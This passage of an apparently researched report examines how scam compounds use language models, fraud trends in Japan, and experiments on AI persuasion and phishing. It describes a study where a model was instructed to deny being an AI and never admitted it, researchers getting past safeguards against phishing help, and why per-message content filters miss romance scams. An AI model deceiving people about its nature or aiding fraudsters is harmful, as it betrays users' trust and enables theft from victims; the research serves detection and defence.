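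Gressel and colleagues had heard of automated first contact but not of a model that handled all of the trust-building. Practice has changed somewhat since then. The "Date Bait" network used a chatbot, connected through the API, to greet men who clicked on its advertisements, ask what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, and send them to Telegram. There, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside further automation. The network was a working business rather than a small test, but a "mentor" still took over to press victims for money.

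That handover matches the insiders' account. They said syndicates reserved the final stage for senior staff because one mistake could waste weeks of work and because the job involved running the fake investment platform as well as reading the victim's mood. The study attributes this view to all 145 insiders, but its tally lists 127 who described systematic handovers. By either number, the practice looks standard. Some scammers still used ChatGPT in the final stage. The "Date Bait" mentors used it to write and translate their demands, and the "False Witness" scammers used it to draft payment instructions.

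NDTV reports that UNODC found recruitment advertisements seeking speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. This suggests that translation software hasn't made language skills worthless to scam operators, although Di Girolamo argues that better translation lets them hire workers regardless of those skills. The advertisements don't show why recruiters want these speakers. They may need them for phone and video calls or to check a model's output, or they may want them because people are more persuasive in a language they know.

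Scam compounds also use both AI and people for video calls. Gressel and colleagues found that compounds routinely used face-swapping software for short calls meant to prove that a persona was real. UN News (2026) also lists deepfakes and voice cloning among the networks' uses of AI. But in late October 2026, a recruiter on Telegram was still offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work night shifts in Pakistan, and was looking for a "real model" in Vietnam to target Europeans. A Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements told Le (2026), in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, that these details are signs of jobs making video calls for romance scams. The high pay suggests that face-swapping doesn't work equally well in every call.

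In its July 2026 assessment, UNODC forecasts that criminal groups will adopt agentic AI (systems that carry out many steps with little supervision) to find and manipulate victims. In the cases documented up to then, people worked with models, with some automation at the start of the scam.

### What automation would mean for trafficked workers

A compound that needed fewer people to chat with victims would have less reason to buy trafficked workers. Gressel and colleagues also expect police pressure on the compounds to push syndicates towards automation, since software is harder to raid than a building. But they warn that automation would not immediately end the reliance on forced labour, and for now AI could even make conditions in the compounds worse.

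One reason is that a faster worker can be given a higher quota. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. He said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. Records he smuggled to the Associated Press show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026). That is roughly 1,700 new targets a day, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message.

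One Burmese survivor told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once, and that its poems and flirtatious messages made victims trust the scammers more. Compound workers commonly ran dozens of chats at once with scripts alone, so his caseload does not by itself show how much ChatGPT helped. It may have improved the quality of his messages as much as it increased their number. The bosses decide how workers use any time saved. Okindo's bosses required him to get deposits from at least two estate agents a day, and they beat workers who missed their targets, or shocked them with electric batons.

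AI also makes it easier for bosses to monitor workers whose languages they don't speak. KT can translate its stored chat logs into Chinese for overseers. Di Girolamo examined another product, CloudSeven, which monitored employees' screens and was advertised as producing AI-generated reports on their behaviour. Its code could call more than 20 models and model providers, but Di Girolamo could not determine which, if any, handled the monitoring. The group behind CloudSeven shut down in December 2025. Demand for such products will continue, because compounds with workers from many countries need some way to check what they write.

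Better translation may also let traffickers exploit a wider range of people. If workers no longer need English to defraud Americans, recruiters can deceive people who would once have been of little use to the compounds. UNODC has identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds. Translation tools may have contributed to that spread, but so have the syndicates' search for victims in new markets and recruitment networks that run through Africa and the Middle East.

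The physical industry also shows no decline that would suggest software has taken over. Amnesty International counted 86 compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Amnesty also found signs that operations were splitting into smaller ones, some in residential areas. In Myanmar, satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds built after a crackdown in late 2025, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by the Altoona Mirror (2026). Smaller sites are harder for rescuers to find, and they might have more use for automation because they have less room for staff and more reason to stay unnoticed.

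The Poipet accounts contain some evidence of the workers' conditions. Users recorded employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and generated advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. Other conversations mentioned apparent detention, attempts to escape, and the criminal charges that trafficked workers might face for scams they had been forced to commit. OpenAI could not determine the individuals' circumstances. Banning such a network may therefore cut off workers who are using ChatGPT to find out how to leave, as well as the people who run it.

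## Japan: did AI remove the language barrier?

Outsiders find it hard to write convincing Japanese, partly because its levels of politeness, like those of Korean, are easy to get wrong. A common claim is that this difficulty protected Japan from foreign fraudsters until language models could write Japanese well. Fraud losses have risen steeply since ChatGPT appeared, which is consistent with the claim. But more than half of the rise in 2025 came from scams that mostly rely on a live Japanese speaker on the phone, and gangs abroad recruit such speakers.

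### Who makes the claim

The best-known claim that AI removed Japan's language barrier comes from Proofpoint, an American email security company. Its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said in 2025 that phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or card details) had long been rare in Japanese because hackers could not speak the language or match the culture. With ChatGPT, Kalember said, "That barrier that Japan used to have is no longer" (The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*). Kalember gave the example of a supplier asking a stranger at a school district to change the billing details on a contract. A language model can write such a request in Japanese with the right courtesies.

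Bernama (2025) reports the figures behind a similar statement by Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint Japan. The company counted 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025. It found that 81.4% of the 240 million with sender data targeted Japanese speakers.

Proofpoint has a commercial interest in the claim, since companies have more reason to buy email filters if their staff can no longer spot a fake. Its head of business in Asia-Pacific and Japan told Computer Weekly that sales there were growing three times faster than worldwide. The claim may still be right, but the company's own data support it less well than its executives suggest. Scam emails began to increase sharply around February 2022, according to Sarawak Tribune (2025), about nine months before ChatGPT's release. Proofpoint's *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* also notes that high-volume phishing of Japan "is not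 new" and cites the company's 2020 report on Japanese-language campaigns.

CoGUI is a ready-made toolkit for running fake websites, and Proofpoint thinks its users are probably Chinese-speaking criminals. These users sent more than 172 million messages in January 2025, mostly posing as Amazon. A typical message asks the reader to update an account, and a scammer could copy that wording from a genuine email and reuse it without a model. A model would help much more with Kalember's supplier, who needs a new, tactful letter for each target, but the CoGUI figures don't measure that kind of fraud.

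The concentration on Japan is also odd if language models are the main cause, because the models can also write Korean, Arabic and French. Something specific to Japan probably matters as well, such as a phishing kit built around Japanese brands or the value of Japanese brokerage accounts. By mid-April 2025, twelve securities firms had reported fraudulent sales of about $350 million and purchases of about $315 million through hacked accounts. Proofpoint could not confirm that CoGUI's users were responsible.

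*PhishLLM*, a paper by Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui, supports a narrower claim, that language models can produce realistic Japanese phishing emails, but it tested the emails on detection software rather than on people. Anbazhagan, writing for the rival email-security company Abnormal, lists wrong Japanese honorifics among the signs that still give attackers away. Abnormal sells software that looks for such signs, so it has the opposite incentive, to say that they remain.

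There is little evidence that the police share Proofpoint's view. Particle.news' *Japan’s 2025 Cybercrime* says the police blame record online banking losses on phishing scaled up with generative AI, but its headline overstates the losses tenfold. Xinhua's *Record $65 million lost in online banking fraud in Japan in 2025* (2026) gives the correct figure of about 10.4 billion yen.

### What the police count

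The police use the term "special fraud" for scams in which criminals deceive strangers by telephone or other remote means. Until 2026, the police counted investment and romance fraud on social media separately.

| Category, 2025 | Losses (yen) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Special fraud | 142.3 billion | +98% |
| Fake-police scams, included in the row above | 98.5 billion | First year counted |
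| Social media investment and romance fraud | 183.4 billion | +44% |
| Special fraud and social media fraud together | 325.7 billion | +64% |
| Online banking theft, counted separately | 10.4 billion | about +20% |

The first and third rows come from *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*, a Nippon.com article. Its figure for losses to police impersonation, 100.5 billion yen, is higher than the 98.5 billion in Jiji Press' *Fake Police Scams in Tokyo Down Nearly 40 Pct in Jan.-May* (2026), apparently because the Nippon.com article uses a slightly wider definition. The combined total appears in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Request for Strengthening Countermeasures to Prevent Victimization by Special Fraud* (2026).

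In 2026 the police added social media fraud to the "special fraud" category, so headline figures for that year can't be compared with the 142.3 billion yen of 2025. Under the new definition, losses from January to September 2026 were 261 billion yen, up 22.8% from the same months of 2025, according to FORSMILE's *【警察から「その振込先は詐欺に使われた口座」と連絡が来たら】11月9日から警察と30金融機関の連携が全国で開始* (2026), a blog that relays police statistics. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports losses of 176 billion yen for the first half of 2026, up 45%, but for "internet-enabled fraud", which is a different category.

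Japanese police sort these cases by the story the scammer told, so the published totals do not show whether the scammer was a native speaker or used a language model.

### Which scams need spoken Japanese

Scammers posing as police tell much the same story as South Korea's fake prosecutors, though the supposed crime may also involve a mobile phone contract in the victim's name. Many then move the conversation to a messaging app and show a false arrest warrant. *「NTT」名乗る電話、転送先は“警察”* (梅林, 2026) describes a recording in which a caller claiming to work for the phone company NTT reports an illegal contract and transfers the call to a "police officer". The call-blocking company Tobila Systems released the recording with a survey in which more than 90% of victims already knew of the scam, but about 40% had thought the call was real.

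Some of these scammers also appear on video. *AI ビデオ通話分析が明らかにする「ニセ警察詐欺」の心理操作構造* (柏村, 2025) analyses a real video call between a victim and a fake prosecutor. As in the Korean scams, a scammer who used a text model to write the lines would still need a believable voice to deliver them.

Social media fraud depends much more on written messages than phone fraud does. Fukuoka's prefectural police (2026) found that over 90% of victims in 2025 were using LINE when the scammer proposed the false investment. A foreign scammer with a good language model could handle much of that conversation in Japanese. If AI had removed the language barrier, we would therefore expect written scams to grow faster than spoken ones.

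In 2025, social media fraud losses rose by 44%, while special fraud losses, most of them from fake-police scams, rose by 98%. The first eight months of 2026 were more mixed, according to police figures in FORSMILE's *【ATMでお金が返ってくることは絶対にありません】還付金詐欺は件数が10.0%減ったのに被害額は7.2%増えた* (2026). The second column below is an interpretation.

| Scam, January to August 2026 | Japanese the scammer needs | Cases | Losses (yen) |
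|---|---|---|---|
| Fake police | Live speech, sometimes on video | 6,346 (−4.1%) | 72.9 billion (+27.0%) |
| "It's me", posing as a relative | Live speech | 2,739 (+20.9%) | 10.4 billion (+19.3%) |
| Social media investment | Mostly written chat | 7,097 (+49.4%) | 93.7 billion (+53.8%) |
| Social media romance | Mostly written chat, often long | 3,506 (+0.4%) | 32.6 billion (+0.8%) |

Investment fraud grew fastest, as would be expected if AI had removed the language barrier, but romance fraud hardly grew. Romance scammers have to sound affectionate as well as natural, so they need good Japanese at least as much as investment scammers do. In Fukuoka, about 83% of romance frauds also used an investment as the pretext for payment, so the two scams differ mainly in how they begin.

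### Japanese speakers in overseas compounds

As in South Korea, gangs also recruit people who already speak the language. In August 2025, police in Aichi Prefecture arrested 29 Japanese nationals who had been brought back from Cambodia, on suspicion of running phone scams there (The Japan Times, 2025). Groups in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos recruit fraudsters from Japan, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in ThePrint's *Japan hires new AI police chief to tackle rising online scams* (2026). Neither source shows how many of these people went willingly and how many were trafficked.

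Japanese criminals also commit some of the fraud that comes from abroad. Japanese police blame much of the recent increase on *tokuryū*, loose crime groups whose members often do not know one another and whose leaders give orders through encrypted apps. The Star's *Yakuza alternative groups scam record US$920mil* (2026) reports that some of these groups have bases overseas. Members of a Japanese gang that moves to Cambodia still speak Japanese, so a call from abroad is weak evidence that a model wrote the caller's lines.

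Foreigners do take part in scam jobs that need little Japanese. Asia News Network's *Number of short-term foreign visitors involved in scams in Japan triples* describes visitors who answered social media offers to "transport goods" and ended up collecting or carrying cash from victims. Police believe some of the groups using them have links to China.

The supply of Japanese speakers could explain the rise in fake-police scams even if AI played no part, but nobody has published a yearly count of Japanese callers in the compounds. Arrests in Japan can't replace that count, because callers abroad are hard for police to reach. Of the 2,338 people police dealt with for special fraud in 2025, 1,379 had collected money and only 69 were main perpetrators.

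### Phone numbers, adverts and bank transfers

Many fake-police scams begin with a call from a foreign number, often one with the +1 code used by the United States and Canada. Scammers also make the numbers of real police stations appear on victims' phones. Some calls begin with a recorded message, and a person joins only if the target presses a key. The National Police Agency's *Cyber Police Agency Letter 2025 Vol.12* (2025) describes this method in calls to companies from scammers posing as banks. The method does not need a language model, and it lets a few Japanese speakers concentrate on people who have already responded.

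Fukuoka's prefectural police (2025) logged about 4,100 "it's me" calls in the first half of 2025, up from about 500 a year earlier. The category then included callers posing as police. Completed and attempted frauds of this type rose from 38 to 343, or from roughly one case per 13 logged calls to one per 12. This suggests that scammers called far more often but did not become much more persuasive. The calculation uses rounded figures from one prefecture, and people may have become more willing to report calls.

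In Tokyo, fake-police losses fell by 38.3% in January to May 2026, to about 6.2 billion yen, while losses nationwide rose by 24.2% to 40.3 billion. Scammers could use the same models against people in Tokyo and elsewhere, so model quality can't explain the difference. Call blocking is a plausible reason. Tokyo's police added international call blocking to their crime prevention app in December 2025, and downloads doubled to about 2 million in seven months. But the app may not be the whole explanation, because losses also fell by 20.1% in Kyoto in the first half of the year (Kyoto Prefecture, 2026), though on only 53 cases. Tokyo's fall also may not last, since Tokyo police tables (2026) appear to show 235 fake-police cases in July, up from 175 a year earlier.

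Total fraud losses in Tokyo still rose by 46% to 34.4 billion yen in the first half of 2026, as social media scams grew (The Tokyo Reporter, *Tokyo fraud losses surge 46% to staggering ¥34.4 billion*, 2026). Blocking calls does not stop those scams, because many victims of investment fraud first see an advert. Kanagawa's prefectural police describe false adverts that use the names or photographs of famous people, followed by a long exchange of messages and an online bank transfer. INTERNET Watch (2026) reported that Japan's consumer affairs centre was still warning about such adverts in September 2026. More or better-targeted adverts could explain why investment fraud grew while romance fraud did not. AI may help scammers make the adverts, but that is different from removing a language barrier in conversation.

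Online banking may explain why victims now lose so much in each fake-police scam. The average loss per case rose by about a third in the first eight months of 2026, to 11.5 million yen, even as the number of cases fell. Fake officers often tell victims to transfer all their savings so that investigators can "check" the money. Someone who banks online can do this without meeting a bank clerk who might ask questions. Hyogo's prefectural police (2026) reported sharp rises in 2025 in losses through online banking and in the share of working-age victims. Better persuasion could also raise the average loss, so these figures do not rule out that AI contributed.

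### Timing and comparisons with other countries

Annual losses to special fraud, on the old definition, were about 45 billion yen in 2023, 72 billion in 2024 and 142 billion in 2025. *Financial Losses Soar as Cases of Scams Jump in Japan*, also on Nippon.com, gives the earlier figures. The largest jump came in the third year after ChatGPT's release. Gangs may have needed time to adopt it, and some had done so by February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts that were translating romance scams into Japanese. But fake-police scams with false warrants had been spreading since about 2023, which would also produce a delayed rise. New models have appeared too often to link a rise in annual losses to any one of them.

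Phishing is a better test because it depends on text and is counted more often. Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing received 1.196 million reports in the first half of 2025, or about 199,000 a month, nearly double the number a year earlier, according to The Japan Times (2025). FORSMILE gives 94,661 for September 2026, less than half that monthly average. Models had not become worse at Japanese in the meantime, so language was evidently not the only constraint on phishing. Filters, police action or a change in what people report could have reduced the number.

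Comparisons with other countries seem at first to support the claim. Scammers never needed AI to write English to Singaporeans or Mandarin to people in Taiwan, and losses fell in both places while Japan's rose. Singapore's losses fell to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, from over S$500 million a year earlier (Chua, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, 2026). Taiwan's losses in June 2026 were 47% lower than in June 2025 (SETN, *最新打詐成果曝光！6月財損狂降47% 刑事局跨域「聯防阻詐5.5億」*, 2026).

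Removing a language barrier in Japan should have little effect on losses in Singapore and Taiwan, yet those losses fell. Something else, perhaps better prevention, can therefore change national totals by large amounts, and Japan may have had less of it. Fraud has also grown where language was never much of a barrier. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) cites an FBI estimate of 16.6 billion dollars in losses for 2024, and makes a similar claim about chatbots and English.

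Police could test the claim more directly with the messages that victims keep on their phones. If language models removed the barrier, scam messages sent after late 2022 should contain fewer errors in politeness and phrasing than older ones, especially when the scammers turn out to speak no Japanese. Fewer errors would not show whether better Japanese earned the scammers more money.

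## A week of chat with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam insiders, also tested whether a language model wins more trust than a person. Crime statistics can't show this, because nobody sees the same victim approached both ways. In the experiment, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, one of whom was secretly a language model. The volunteers trusted the model more, and more of them did what it asked. But the human partners were not experienced scammers, so the result is good evidence that a model can do this work and much weaker evidence that it does it better than a compound's staff.

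### Seven days on WhatsApp

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and affiliated networks. Four took part only in a pilot. The other 32 enrolled in the main study, but ten withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. The 22 who finished, 14 women and 8 men, came from 12 countries. Most had a university degree, and all reported being proficient in English.

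Participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to chat with each partner in English, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day. Partners posed as the opposite sex, but the conversations stayed platonic. An ethics board approved the deception, and staff checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress. The researchers told participants the truth at the end.

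The partners used similar personas and followed a seven-day agenda based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but neither had a fixed script. The model played a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, both in their early thirties. The first days covered small talk, hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day, the model's persona claimed to be ill, to win sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh, it asked the participant to install and review that app. The human partner also asked the participant to install an app that day. Both apps were harmless, and the request simulated the point at which a scammer steers a victim to a fake investment platform.

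The model in the chats was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so that later messages could refer back to it. Other software made the timing and style look human and restarted the conversation after long silences. The researchers instructed the model to deny being an AI. In a separate check, they gave the same instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked directly whether they were AIs, using five questions 20 times each. None of the 300 replies contained an admission.

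After the week, participants rated each partner on 13 statements from three established questionnaires. They covered reliability (such as keeping promises), emotional trust (such as being safe to confide in), trust in online conversation, and a sense of connection. The researchers averaged the scales into an overall trust score.

### Higher trust, and six more installations

Overall trust was higher for the model than for the person (p = 0.007). If people on average trusted both equally, a difference at least this large would appear in about seven of every thousand experiments. The published effect size, 0.637, matches the average gap between a participant's two scores divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about three quarters of participants would have trusted the model more.

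The model's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). It was also ahead on reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but those differences could more easily be due to chance. Reliability seems closer to what a victim has to believe before handing over money. One of the connection statements was about feeling less lonely after the chats, so the overall score partly measures how pleasant the conversations were.

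Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and one called its company "almost addictive". The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs and were probably available for fewer hours. The experiment can't separate the effect of better messages from that of more messages. Either would help a scammer, though a compound worker on a long shift may have more time to chat than a university employee.

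On the last day, 46% of participants (about 10 of 22) complied with the model's request and 18% (about 4) complied with the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the model's rate significantly higher, but they report no statistical test, and the two percentages alone are not enough to run one.

Every participant received both requests, so the same person may appear in both counts. People who installed both apps, or neither, showed no sign of complying more readily with one partner. The comparison therefore depends on the people who installed exactly one app, and their number can't be worked out from the percentages. The table lists every possible number, with the p-value from an exact McNemar test. The p-value is the chance that coin flips would divide these people at least as unevenly.

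| Installed both apps | Only the model's | Only the human's | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Only the first row falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. That row is quite possible, since it would take only four people who install whatever a friendly partner suggests. A count of how many people installed both apps would settle the question without identifying anyone. Outsiders can't make that count because the researchers withheld the chat transcripts to protect participants. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) explain in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* that the conference's check of the study's materials also excluded the trust and compliance results.

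### Which flaws favour the model

The choice of human partners probably favours the model most. They were university staff with six hours of training over two days, whereas compound workers get weeks of training, then months of practice under threat of punishment. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their staff probably did worse than a real syndicate would. The gap between the partners does not measure uplift, because staff with so little training are not the best alternative to a model. If an experienced scammer had persuaded eight of the 22 instead of four, the gap would have shrunk from six people to two.

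The paper also doesn't give the number of human partners. If there were only a few, one dull conversationalist could have lowered the human scores noticeably. The p-value of 0.007 accounts for chance in who took part, but not in which staff members they talked to.

The difference between the apps probably helped the model too. The model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. The model's persona had mentioned its app two days earlier and claimed to have worked on it, which made the request a personal favour. Some participants may also have found a productivity app more useful. The researchers could have avoided both problems by swapping the apps and pretexts for half of the participants.

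Several other features of the study inflated both compliance rates without clearly favouring either partner. Gressel and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that partners introduced themselves as members of the study team, and that the model's request was a shortened link to an app with few downloads. Such a link would be a warning sign from a stranger, but a participant could reasonably trust it from a researcher. No money was at stake either. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would send their savings if a model asked.

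The daily minimum of 15 minutes kept participants from ignoring either partner. If anything, it probably helped the human, since participants chose to write much more to the model. Because of the minimum, the experiment couldn't test how well a model holds the attention of a stranger who is free to stop replying, as many scam targets do.

The small sample makes the gap uncertain in both directions but doesn't by itself bias the result towards the model. The effect of the withdrawals is harder to judge. Everyone chatted with both partners, so people didn't drop out of one group more than the other, but those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed at least one of the chats. If none of the ten who left would have installed anything, the rates fall to 31% and 13%.

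Gressel and colleagues argue that their educated participants were probably harder to deceive than typical targets. Typical targets may therefore be deceived more often, but that doesn't show that the model's lead over the person would be larger among them. Using English may have understated the model's advantage, because a compound worker writing in a language he barely knows should gain more from a model than a university employee writing in English. The experiment therefore can't show how much a model would help scammers working in Korean, Japanese or Thai, and the effect could be larger or smaller than the one it measured. Both models are also long out of date, and newer ones might do better.

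It is unclear how the study's length affected the results. Real romance scams last weeks or months, which gives a model more time to contradict itself. Even within a week, the model sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants accepted simple excuses.

After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to reinterpret old clues once the answer is known. Hindsight bias can explain why people felt they should have known, but not their accuracy, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Participants had evidently noticed real differences but had not acted on them. One had asked whether the partner was using AI to reply, and believed the denial. A timely warning might therefore help some victims, although real targets don't have a human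 partner for comparison or know that exactly one of two partners is a machine.

### Three filters, four kinds of conversation

A content filter is a separate program that labels messages to or from a model as harmful or harmless. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 conversations of each of four types. The romance scams covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money. Three human experts checked a random 40% of them for realism. In the e-commerce scams, a buyer pretends to have paid too much and demands the difference back.

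The filters read one message at a time, and a single flag counted as a flag for the whole conversation.

| Share of conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance scams | 2.0%, none correctly | 18.8%, none correctly | 1.6%, none correctly |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

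Although every romance conversation was a scam, Gressel and colleagues counted a flag as correct only if another language model judged the flagged content to be actually harmful, and that model found none that was. In one case, OpenAI's filter had labelled affectionate teasing about the victim's awkwardness as harassment. Long conversations also give a filter more chances to make such mistakes. With about 280 messages in each romance scam, OpenAI's 18.8% amounts to roughly one false alarm per 1,300 messages.

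OpenAI and Google built their filters mainly to find abusive or toxic language, and unsurprisingly both missed every type of scam. Llama Guard 3 is more informative because its categories include non-violent crime and it caught most of the non-romance scams. But the comparison doesn't separate the type of scam from its stage, because the tax and e-commerce conversations contained threats or demands for money and the romance conversations contained neither. Llama Guard might have flagged a romance scam once the scammer brought up a payment. The test is still realistic for a scam company that uses a model only to build trust, since compounds usually have a senior worker take over for the payment.

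### Messages that are harmless one by one

A filter that reads messages separately can use only what each message reveals by itself. That information can be written as a ratio:

R = P(message | scam) / P(message | ordinary chat)

A message with R = 50 is fifty times as likely in a scam as in an ordinary chat, and a demand for gift cards to pay a tax bill might score that high. Friends ask each other whether they've had lunch about as often as romance scammers ask their targets, so R for that question is close to 1 and it is no evidence either way. More such messages don't help a filter that scores each one separately, because a hundred ratios of 1 multiplied together still make 1. A more sensitive filter would mostly flag more friends and couples.

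A text to a wrong number, quick affection, hints of wealth and a move to another app can each be innocent, but few friendships include all of them in that order. Gressel and colleagues therefore propose judging whole conversations, for instance by looking for intimacy that grows unusually fast and is followed by talk of money. A follow-up paper, *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), also proposes raising public awareness and making a habit of checking a person's identity through a second channel.

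Later work supports the proposal. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) tested a detector on 83 real conversations with romance scammers. The part that read messages one at a time caught 7.1% of the conversations. The full system, which keeps a running summary of the conversation, caught all 83. A language model that read each transcript in one go caught 97.6%, so the design of the summary was not essential.

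The full system usually raised its first alarm by the sixth message, in conversations with a median length of 469 messages. It therefore seems to have detected suspicious openings more than slow changes over weeks. The scammers used familiar disguises, posing as military officers, doctors and celebrities, and a less familiar persona might take longer to detect.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Adnan and colleagues found them in 2.7% of ordinary conversations and in 6.6% of harmless ones written to resemble scams, with genuine wrong-number chats causing the most trouble. Suppose a messaging service checked a million conversations, 1,000 of them scams. Even if the system caught every scam, at the 2.7% rate it would also flag about 27,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one warning in 25 would be correct.

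Predicting when a scammer is about to make a demand is also harder than recognising the scam. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 11,573 conversations from victims' reports to a North American consumer organisation. They had models predict, message by message, whether the scammer was about to make the final demand. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, four general-purpose language models scored between 63 and 70. A simple rule based only on how far the conversation had gone scored 78, and a small model trained for the task scored 83. The reports came from victims' memories and the four language models were not the strongest available, so the exact scores may not carry over to live chats.

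Someone also has to be able to see the whole conversation. The agent in the seven-day experiment sent summaries of earlier days with each day's new messages, so the company supplying the model could in principle have followed the relationship as it developed. A compound worker who pastes single messages into ChatGPT reveals much less. If a senior worker takes over to ask for money, the model may never receive the messages in which the talk turns from affection to investment. The victim's phone holds both sides of the conversation, but the main model that Adnan and colleagues used has 671 billion parameters and is far too large to run on a phone. A victim who wanted its protection would have to send private chats to a server.

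## AI-written emails and AI-spoken calls tested on people

The week-long chat experiment had only 22 participants. Most trials of emails and phone calls have been larger, with about 100 to 8,000 people, but they usually tested a single message or recording per person. None of the trials described below took anyone's money, so researchers measured responses that come before payment. Some asked people how credible a message or voice seemed, or what they would do in response. Others recorded whether people clicked a link or gave away information.

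These outcomes can differ a great deal, even though all of them could be called "success". A scammer earns nothing from someone who rates a call as convincing but hangs up, or from someone who clicks a link out of curiosity but closes the page when it asks for a password.

### A tie between AI and human experts

In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now more than two years old, to 101 people recruited at and around universities. They published the results in February 2026 in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. The estimate of a 50-fold rise in profits mentioned earlier comes from an early version of the same study.

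Volunteers agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and told the researchers their institution and field. About half of them were split into two AI groups. For each person in these groups, software searched the web for public information and Claude used the results to write a tailored email, which security researchers call spear phishing. In one of the two groups, the researchers could correct each email before sending it, and they changed the text of about half the emails, mostly by a word or two. A third group received an email from human experts, and a control group received text adapted from ordinary spam. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

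| Source of the email | Recipients | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted | 26 | 3 (12%) |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 (54%) |
| AI alone | 26 | 14 (54%) |
| AI with human corrections | 25 | 14 (56%) |

The AI emails clearly did better than spam. The tie with the experts is less certain, because the groups were too small to rule out a gap of 25 percentage points in either direction. The trial also compared two ways of running a phishing campaign more than it compared writing skill. The experts had less to work with and wrote about an interdisciplinary research project that might appeal to people in many fields, while the AI emails could mention a recipient's own projects and collaborators. Among people who explained their decision, about 40% in the AI groups said that personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

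A technical error further complicates the comparison. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link appeared in an expanded form that the researchers had not intended. Of those 11 recipients, 8 clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as planned. If the error made people more likely to click, the AI emails did better than the experts' intended version. But the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

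Researchers in some of these trials overcame safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with phishing.

### What a click is worth

The AI's advantage in cost is much clearer than its advantage in persuasion. Heiding and colleagues researched four targets and wrote the emails by hand, which took about 34 minutes per target. The automated version cost about four cents.

To turn clicks into profits, they assumed that each successful fraud earns $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one. They had no data on how often phishing clicks lead to payment, so they borrowed this range from the share of visitors who become customers on legitimate websites. At their middle value of 2.35%, an email with a 54% click rate earns:

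0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73

That is true whether an expert or a model wrote the email. But the estimate assumes that an expert's email takes half an hour of human time and an automated one takes a minute. If the scammer could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the expert would make about $1.20 an hour more than that, and the person running the automated system about $98 an hour more. Almost all of the difference comes from the time saved. The scammer would have to email nearly 10,000 people to recover the estimated $16,120 cost of building the system.

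The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. That may be reasonable for a fake login page that collects passwords automatically. In a fake-prosecutor call or a romance scam, most of the work comes after the first contact, so an estimate based on clicks would greatly exaggerate the scammer's profit.

Heiding and Lermen later worked with Reuters to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. This is close to the 12% for ordinary spam in the first trial, but the similarity means little because the people and the emails were different. The result shows that some older people will click on an email written by a chatbot, but not how many would have clicked on one written by a person, so it doesn't measure uplift.

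### A field trial at a German university

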